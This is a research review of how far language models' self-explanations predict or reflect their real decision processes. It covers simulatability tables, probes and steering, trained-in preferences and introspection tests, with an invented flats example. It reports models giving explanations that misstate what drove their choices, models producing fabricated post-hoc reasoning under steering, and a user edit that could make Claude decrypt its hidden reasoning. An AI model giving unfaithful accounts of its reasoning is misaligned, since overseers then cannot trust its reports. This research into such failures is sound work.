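
| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
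| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
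| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent after normalising. Qwen 3's results improved with each increase in size, but Gemma's stopped improving at 4 billion parameters, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. More reasoning before the answer slightly improved Sonnet 4.5's results but did not improve GPT-5.2's.

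Part of the remaining error comes from models that answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could help an observer predict. The researchers reran two models many times and calculated the score of an observer who always predicted the model's most common answer to each question. This gave a maximum normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, less than half of the maximum for each model, so randomness is not the main source of error.

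Without explanations, the observers expected the answer to change too often. On pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, they predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent, so some of the gain may come from text that makes the original answer look firm, whatever reasons it contains. The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The paper's breakdown covers far fewer predictions for the strong observers, so the two groups may have been tested on different mixes of models.

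The averages also hide misleading explanations. For the ten models the researchers report on, all five observers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, although their definition doesn't require any observer to have been right before seeing the explanation. In the income data, changing race or sex didn't make a misleading explanation more likely. The largest increase in the breast cancer data came from changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy, which multiplied the rate of misleading explanations by 1.83.

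The study has an important limitation for follow-up explanations because its results combine cases where the model answered first with cases where it explained first. The researchers randomly varied the order.

### Stated and revealed preferences

The normalised gain averaged 42.8 per cent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 per cent on the self-driving car dilemmas. For the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models, the explanations of their answers to the dilemmas made the observers' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent, meaning its explanations increased the observers' errors by nearly a third. This is a reason for caution in research on preferences, because the dilemmas come closer than any of the medical questions to asking a model what it favours.

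Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which the two differ. A car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle, it would have chosen to continue both times. Its choices fit a preference for saving the women, which its explanation never mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma. Each model answered each version only once, so a proper test would repeat both versions many times.

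In the flats example, a researcher can compare the two kinds of preference as amounts of money. In one branch of the saved conversation, the researcher asks a follow-up question about how much extra rent the shorter journey is worth. Suppose the answer is 400 euros a month. In new conversations, the researcher keeps the journeys the same and varies the difference in rent.

| Extra monthly rent for the nearer flat | Share of runs choosing it |
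|---|---|
| 150 euros | 75% |
| 250 euros | 60% |
| 350 euros | 40% |
| 450 euros | 20% |

In these invented results, the model is evenly split at about 300 euros. At 400, the amount it named, it would choose the nearer flat in only about 30 per cent of runs. The model is right that it values the shorter journey at more than 250 euros, but it overstates that value by about 100. The amount it names may also vary between runs, so the researcher should sample it perhaps twenty times before comparing it with the model's choices.

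### Why ALMANACS found no benefit

An earlier study of simulatability, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), came to the opposite conclusion. It tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict the yes/no answers of two small models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). The questions covered twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and power-seeking. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and in the test questions, some blanks held phrases that had not appeared before.

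GPT-4 had to predict each model's probability of answering yes. The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, with 0 as a perfect score. Without explanations, the average distance was 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 for Vicuna. With the models' own written explanations, it was 0.10 for both. The slight increase for Vicuna came mostly from one topic, situational awareness, where the distance rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Three other kinds of explanation, such as lists of the words that most influenced the answer, didn't reliably help either.

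To check that GPT-4 could use a good explanation, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. A rough description of the formula reduced the distance from 0.54 to 0.30, and its exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who made the same kind of predictions also showed no clear benefit, on average, from the language model's explanations. GPT-4's limits as a predictor therefore do not fully explain the null result.

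The designs differ in what the observer could learn from an explanation. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, and had to extract a general rule and apply it to new phrases. It could already learn a good deal about the model from the ten answers, which left less for the explanations to add. Observers in the 2026 study saw one answer and its explanation, then predicted the answer to a question that was usually almost the same. That task is easier, and the gain shrank as the researchers allowed more features to differ between the questions.

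The age of the models probably explains less of the difference. Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna are weak by current standards, but Qwen 3 1.7B is smaller than both, and its explanations still raised accuracy by 5.3 points. The topics may matter more, since many in ALMANACS resemble the dilemmas on which the newer study found its smallest gain. ALMANACS also asked for the explanation after showing the model its answer, as a follow-up question does. Neither study tested these differences separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

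In the flats example, the two results together suggest that an explanation of one choice may help predict the model's next choice when the rent changes slightly, but may not help predict its choice between a houseboat and a farmhouse.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two orders. Three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

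| Model | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.5 | 22.3 |

Reasons written before the answer helped about five to seven times as much as those written after it, but this doesn't show that they were that much more faithful. The researchers asked for a concise explanation after the answer but for step-by-step reasoning before it, so length and detail changed along with the order. Both questions in a pair were also about the same passage, and the reasoning could give away facts that the second question asked for. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which nearly settles how it will answer when asked when that office was founded.

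To test how much of the benefit was specific to the model, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models' answers. The gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama's own answers. Most of the gain came from information about the passage that applied to any competent reader.

Mayne and colleagues found the reverse. Explanations that Qwen 3 models addressed to the user helped observers more than the same models' reasoning traces, although the traces were over five times as long. The researchers suggest that observers may have struggled to find the important parts of the traces. The two studies used different kinds of questions, and neither tested explanations requested after a model had answered with only a letter. Still, the gains of 3 to 5 points are the nearest available estimate of how much reasons given after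 an answer help observers.

### Whether these tests suit models' explanations at all

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests based on changing the input are poorly suited to self-explanations because they rest on three assumptions that language models violate. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a single model can give different answers and explanations on identical runs. The second is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change an answer. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently, but models can ignore the input and rely on general knowledge. Some still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. The paper adds that artificial edits can provoke refusals or introduce patterns that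 a model exploits.

Better controls would address much of this. A researcher can rerun the question to measure random variation, and make edits that shouldn't matter to measure sensitivity to wording. The objection about independent contributions is harder to answer. If flat A is near both work and school, an explanation that cites the journey to work could be accurate even if moving the workplace doesn't change the choice, because being near the school could be enough to favor flat A. A test that changes one fact at a time would reject that explanation.

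Researchers who measure prediction can also reply that they compare the same observer on the same questions with and without the explanation. A model that answers erratically is harder to predict in both conditions, which lowers the best possible score but doesn't create a gain. The related questions can change several facts at once, so the researchers don't have to assume that each fact contributes independently. Mayne and colleagues also took their questions from real records instead of inventing edits. When they reworded the prompts for Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, the normalised gain stayed between 26.3 and 29.9 per cent. The position paper sets simulatability aside in a footnote as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, and doesn't address this reply.

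The paper's other main doubt is whether models have access to the process that produced their answers. Better predictions don't remove that doubt, because an explanation could help an observer predict a model's other choices even if the model had no such access.

### Separating self-knowledge from a sensible general rule

An explanation such as "People usually value a short journey to work" would help an observer predict the model's choices between flats if the model has learned to choose as people do. But the model could write that sentence without having observed anything about its own decision, and so could any other model.

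As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation the observer saw with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. If only a general rule mattered, the replacement should have helped the observer just as much. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over the three strongest models in each family (Gemini has only two).

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
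|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But another model's explanation produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the same gain, so most of the predictive value is available to an outsider who knows only the question and the answer. On the self-driving car dilemmas, a model's own explanation did better by just 0.9 points.

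The control works best on questions the models answer differently, because one general rule can't then predict all their answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee a longer tenure and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted correctly after reading the model's own explanation and incorrectly after reading the other model's. A researcher could apply this to the flats by finding pairs on which two models choose differently, then swapping their explanations.

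The remaining advantage could have more than one source. Models that reason first can draw on their reasoning trace when they explain, but the Gemma models also showed an advantage without one. In their online summary, Mayne and colleagues say that a model may detect what drove a particular decision, or may have learned facts about its own habits during training. In the second case, a model could truthfully write that it tends to favour short journeys even if something else decided this choice. Both kinds of self-knowledge can improve prediction by the same amount, so telling them apart requires evidence from the model's internal activity.

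## How to compare an explanation with known causes inside the model

An explanation can correctly predict every answer a model gives and still describe the wrong method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. When asked how it got that, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

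The researchers then traced the calculation through the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token and passes to the next layer. They found that one route estimated the sum's rough size while another, in parallel, worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95 without any carrying.

The method Haiku describes and the one it uses both give the right answer, so an observer who believed its explanation would still predict every answer it gets right. The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model and captures only part of the calculation, but that part doesn't match the explanation. Haiku probably learned how people explain addition from its training text, and learned to add in some other way.

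The same uncertainty applies to the flats. If a model's choices agree with its stated reason, both may come from a single weighing of travel time and rent, from two habits it learned separately, or from general knowledge of what people prefer.

Researchers can look for further evidence by reading and altering a model's activations, which requires an open-weight model or a developer's access. They can also train a model to follow a rule they chose, so that they know what drives its choices before they ask it to explain them.

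### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose they average (3, 1) in conversations where the model goes on to choose flat A, and (1, 3) where it goes on to choose flat B. The difference is a direction that points from B towards A:

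$$w=(3,1)-(1,3)=(2,-2)$$

In a new conversation, the activations are (2.5, 2). The probe's score is 2.5 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 1. The average for A would score 4 and the average for B −4, so a score above zero predicts A.

The probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. To test this, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations x while the model is writing, which they call steering:

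$$x'=x+\alpha w$$

With α = −0.5, the activations change from (2.5, 2) to (1.5, 3). Their score is now −3, like that of a conversation in which the model is about to choose B. If the model then chooses B more often, the direction influences its answers.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used both techniques on five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The four tasks were to judge whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe took as input the activations at that last colon, before the model had written anything. The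 researchers built each probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each model, they also took 50 questions per task that it had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The table shows the results averaged over the five models.

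| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logic | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67 per cent of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. The probe must therefore have used the activations to predict most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

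But a model may still change an answer that a probe can already read. On the anachronism task, probes could predict the answers almost perfectly, yet opposite reasoning changed about two thirds of them. In the main text, Cox and colleagues call the models highly robust to changes in their reasoning, which is true of the ellipses but not of the opposite reasoning on this task. Their appendix more accurately says that the models form answers early but can still revise them.

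A weak probe is equally inconclusive. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out the logic answers while they write. But replacing the written steps with an ellipsis changed only 6 per cent of those answers, so the answers seldom depended on the steps. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on this task (24 points), yet its answers were also the most predictable. The early activations may contain logic answers in a form that such a simple probe can't detect.

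Nor does an early answer make later reasons false, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) already acknowledged.

### What steering did to the answers and the reasons

Cox's team then steered the models towards the wrong answer on questions they had got right. According to the paper's abstract, this reversed more than half of the answers. But a model reduced to guessing between two options would also be wrong half the time, so the researchers also steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. At high strengths, random steering changed about half of the answers too. Steering along the probe's direction always changed more, and the gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose answers changed least under random steering.

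GPT-5 mini classified the reasoning that accompanied the reversed answers. In one case, a model had first judged "telling on people" to be inappropriate. After steering, it equated this with commendable whistleblowing and approved of it. In another, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

To check the classifier, the researchers had it relabel a random sample of 200 replies. The first round of labels shows how common each pattern was.

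| The written reasoning | Replies |
|---|---|
| A false statement that supports the new answer | 47 |
| True statements that don't support the new answer | 40 |
| False statements that don't support it either | 108 |
| Apparently sound reasoning | 5 |

Cox and colleagues take the coherent false arguments as evidence that steering changed a particular belief without damaging the model's ability to reason. That may be true of those 47 replies, but more than half of the sample was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger. Steering can put a model into states that no ordinary question would produce. The second round of labeling gave 163 of the 200 replies the same label as the first, and the paper reports no check by human readers.

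The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have partly affected the answer directly. They suggest stopping earlier to separate the two effects. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model that learned to reason before answering, steering changed only slightly more answers than random steering did.

### A mark of correctness on each option

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (ICML 2026) looks for the answer even earlier, in the list of options. In three families of models, the researchers found a "correctness direction" in the last few tokens of each option and in the separator that follows. This direction reflects the model's estimate of how correct that option is. When the researchers steered with it, the models made up reasoning for whichever option the researchers had selected. Post-hoc reasoning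 was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

If models treated flats the same way, the activations at the end of the line about flat A would already contain an assessment of it. But neither flat is more correct than the other, so researchers would have to test whether a similar direction exists for preferences.

In a related experiment, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) derived a correctness direction from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and used it to steer answers to the other 617. Steering towards correctness instead of away from it raised the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the share by −0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the correctness direction changed it by −0.3. The scoring counted words shared with known right and wrong answers, so a change in vocabulary could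 account for some of the gain.

Other attempts have been less successful. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answer, probes predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether the first answer was right. The researchers used those predictions to decide when to steer a model towards keeping its answer. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. For OLMo-2 7B, the learned steering direction worked no better than a random one.

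Steering can also change how a model explains itself. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) includes a choice between a holiday now and a longer one in a year. The unsteered model chose to go now and explained the trade-off, while the steered model preferred to wait and gave no justification. So a researcher who steers a choice can't assume that every difference in the explanation comes from the new answer.

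Suppose a researcher steers the model into giving the one-letter answer "B", switches the steering off and asks why. If the software recalculates everything from the text, the conversation is identical to one where the researcher inserted the "B", so the explanation can't reflect the steering. The researcher has to keep the altered activations in memory to learn more than swapping the letter would show.

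### Training known preferences into a model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, chose the cause themselves. They invented decisions for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo, with five features per decision. For each feature, they drew a random weight between −100 and +100. The character always picks the option with the higher score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i x_i$$

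Here w is the weight of a feature and x is its value on a common scale. The weights can go against common sense. If a character gives a long journey to work a weight of +50 and a high rent a weight of −20, the character chooses the cheaper flat farther from work, partly because it is farther away.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each feature.

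The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with those behind the choices. For the third and fifth rows, the researchers had also trained the models on examples of accurate reports about other characters.

| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reports from the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
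| Random weights, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of one choice. A model can't use general knowledge about condos to work out whether it was trained to prefer low ceilings, and the untrained models' reports show that guessing has almost no accuracy. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because none of those choices were in their context. And the reports had to match 500 weights, whereas a single sentence about a short journey could easily be right by luck.

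The match is far from complete. With a correlation of 0.54, the real weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the reported ones, and with 0.74 they account for about 55 per cent. The overall figure could also combine accurate reports for some characters with guesses for others. The results for ordinary preferences are harder to interpret because common sense may shape both the choices and the reports.

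A correlation also can't show how the model produced its report. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have created a separate tendency to report the right weights, without the model examining anything.

### Broad habits

Earlier, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, though no training example described them that way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this result requires privileged access to the model's own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious and allow that the training may have taught the models to describe themselves as risk-seeking as well as to make risky choices.

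*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that very small changes are enough, and that a single steering direction could reproduce the full effect of the training. This may be because a push towards risk makes both risky options and the word "risk-seeking" more probable. The description and the choices would then share a cause, but the model could produce the description without examining its choices.

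*Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls these self-descriptions unreliable unless models are trained to report, and leaves open whether such training produces introspection in the strict sense.

### Accurate choices with inaccurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models, whose internals they could inspect. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their choices and the intended weights. Only the largest began to report its learned weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices.

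The researchers then compared two saved stages from the training of a 32-billion-parameter model.

| | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later stage | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Its choices improved modestly between the stages, so someone who looked only at them would have no reason to suspect that its reports had changed so much.

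Atkinson's team removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later stage stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use it. The 14-billion-parameter model's reports became markedly more accurate when the team restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which supports this explanation.

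They also tested whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of a model. They trained 32 pairs of models on single characters, with one model in each pair from the earlier saved stage and one from the later, and calculated how much each trained component contributed to each task. The average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This evidence addresses a shared cause more directly than a correlation does. However, all the accurate reporters came from the later stage and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the gap in similarity may partly reflect some other difference between the stages. Plunkett worked on both studies, so Atkinson and colleagues don't provide a fully independent replication.

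### Whether the models are introspecting

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the prompt alone. It must also draw on a representation of the model's own processing, rather than just use that processing. For example, a model uses its activations to label a film review as positive, but that alone would not count as introspection.

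Singh's team re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better, so the task didn't require any information about the models' internal states.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* had reported some success with Claude models. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which did well on the original test, often reported an injected thought here too. Even when the models could choose a separate answer for manipulation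 by the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They may only have detected that something was unusual.

The critics credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Mayne and colleagues draw the same distinction. The critics don't conclude that models can't introspect.

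Other results conflict. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from its own tests that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies.

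### Ordinary choices and particular decisions

A trained-in rule may be unusually easy for a model to report. The model learns it from thousands of consistent examples, and the rule combines features with familiar names by simple addition. The request for weights also lists the features, so the model never has to identify an unlisted influence, such as a tendency to pick whichever flat comes first.

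*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested models' reports about their ordinary tendencies, such as how readily they agree. After training in self-prediction, the average score for these reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model. Plunkett and colleagues saw much larger gains for ordinary preferences, but they trained and tested their models on the same kind of task, reporting weights.

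Neither Plunkett's team nor Atkinson's asked a model to explain a choice it had just made, so their results don't show whether a recorded answer would distort the reports. A researcher could combine the two designs by training random weights into a model, obtaining a forced choice and then asking why. Each feature's contribution to the choice of flat A over flat B is

$$c_i=w_i\,(x_{i,A}-x_{i,B})$$

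Suppose the trained weights are −60 for a long journey and −20 for a high rent. If flat A has the shortest possible journey and the highest rent, and flat B the reverse, the journey contributes +60 towards A and the rent −20. An accurate explanation should cite the journey. If the journeys from two other flats are equally long, the journey contributes nothing and the rent determines the choice, although the journey still has the larger weight. A model that keeps citing the journey has learned to describe its general preference but not what determined the particular choice.

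## How to use the method on models that reason before answering

If a model writes a reasoning trace before it replies with a letter, the researcher can compare the trace, the letter and the follow-up explanation. Suppose that in its trace about the two flats, the model compares the rents at length, then chooses flat A because the tenant could cycle to work. When the researcher asks why it chose A, the model may repeat the point about cycling, or it may give the more usual reason that the journey is short. The software may also have removed the trace before the second turn, so the model can't see it when it explains its choice.

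### What the trace changes about the choice

Without a trace, the token probability of "A" shows how close the decision was. With one, the model works out the letter from the question and the trace t together, so the overall probability of A is an average over all the traces it might write:

$$P(A\mid\text{question})=\sum_t P(t\mid\text{question})\,P(A\mid\text{question},t)$$

Suppose 60 out of 100 reasoning traces end in favour of flat A. The probability of "A" is 0.99 after each of those traces and 0.01 after each of the other 40. The average is 0.60, but in any single run one answer looks almost certain. The researcher can only discover the 60 to 40 split by running the whole question many times.

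The explanations also need to be sampled from many conversations instead of one, because conversations that end in "A" can now contain different reasoning traces. If half of the traces that lead to A mention cycling and the explanations follow the traces, a hundred explanations from one saved conversation will nearly all mention cycling or nearly all omit it. If each explanation comes from a different conversation, about half will mention it.

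The choice still needs to be checked for stability when a model reasons first. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, reasoning models had a flip rate of 19.4 per cent when the way of asking changed. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the inconsistency score of the Qwen3 models fell from 0.52 for the smallest to 0.10 for the largest. On questions that compared a stated opinion with a choice of action, all eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.41, and the larger ones did no better.

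### Reasoning off, reasoning on, or both

A researcher who wants to study a choice made without prior reasoning, and the explanation that follows it, should switch reasoning off if the model allows it, because the controls with swapped and random letters work best when the model writes nothing before its answer letter. A study of the model's behaviour in ordinary use should leave reasoning on if people normally use the model that way. Comparing the two settings shows what the reasoning contributes, provided that nothing else differs.

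Researchers can't compare answers with reasoning on and off in models that always reason, such as Claude Fable 5.1. On Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lets developers turn reasoning off only when the effort setting is "high" or lower, so both conditions have to stay within that range.

*Incoherent Values?* compared the two modes on six models. It used seven versions of each of 100 statements about the world, ordered from least to most desirable. The models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements 20 times, with the order balanced. In the flats example, this would be like shortening the journey to flat A in six steps and checking that the model never chooses it less often after a step. The paper calls a series of seven results monotone if the share of choices for the statement never falls as the versions become more desirable. It also tested each series for a statistically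 significant upward trend.

| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

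The paper concludes that reasoning makes models' preferences more coherent and matters more than model size. The first three rows support this, since the smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Outside that family, the gains were small, and GLM got worse.

The last two columns complicate the result, because upward trends became rarer in all six models. A flat series also counts as monotone, so a model that rejects flat A in all 20 runs, however short the journey, passes the test without responding to the journey. Reasoning may therefore have made some choices more one-sided instead of more sensitive to the options. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest monotone share with reasoning on, but it also had the flattest results and the fewest upward trends.

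The prompts differed too. With reasoning off, the instruction was to reply with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, it was to take time to reason through the question and then answer in a set format. Because wording alone can shift choices, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Reply limits also varied. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models had 150 or 200 tokens and the others had 3,000. If the GPT limits also covered the reasoning, they may have cut off many replies, and the paper left unreadable replies out of its counts.

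A better comparison for the flats would use "Answer with A or B only" with reasoning on and off, and the same generous length limit each time. The researcher could also run both prompts in both modes, for four conditions in total. With reasoning off, an instruction to reason produces an ordinary reply that gives its reasons first, so the four conditions would also show whether a separate trace has any effect that visible reasons don't.

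### Whether the model can still read its reasoning

The model can use its reasoning trace in a follow-up explanation only if the trace is still part of the conversation. Anthropic's interface returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers send these blocks back with each new message so that the model has the full context. A script that saves only the visible text will lose the blocks, and the model will have to explain its letter without the reasoning that led to it.

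The researcher may be unable to read a trace that is available to the model. With one display setting, Anthropic's interface returns an empty reasoning field, and with another, still in beta, it returns only short progress updates. Chua and Evans (2025) left OpenAI's o1 out of their study, *Inference-Time-Compute*, because they had no access to its reasoning. They asked o1 to summarise what had influenced it, but this failed, and they could not tell whether the cause was the model or OpenAI's restrictions.

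Anthropic now also checks whether anything before a thinking block has changed, to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so the same script can work for one research group and fail for another.

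| What the researcher does | What happens to the thinking block |
|---|---|
| Adds different follow-up questions after the saved answer | It stays, because nothing before it has changed |
| Edits the flats or the system message, but keeps the block | The request fails, or the interface drops the block if the researcher has chosen that setting |
| Sends a block from Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 to an older model | The interface drops it |
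| Sends a block from another, unlinked account | On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the interface drops it and returns no error |

Branching therefore still works, but replication is harder. When a second group reruns published conversations from its own account, the model may write its explanations without the original reasoning traces. Studies should report whether the traces were present in the follow-up turn, and replicators should regenerate the choices as well as the explanations.

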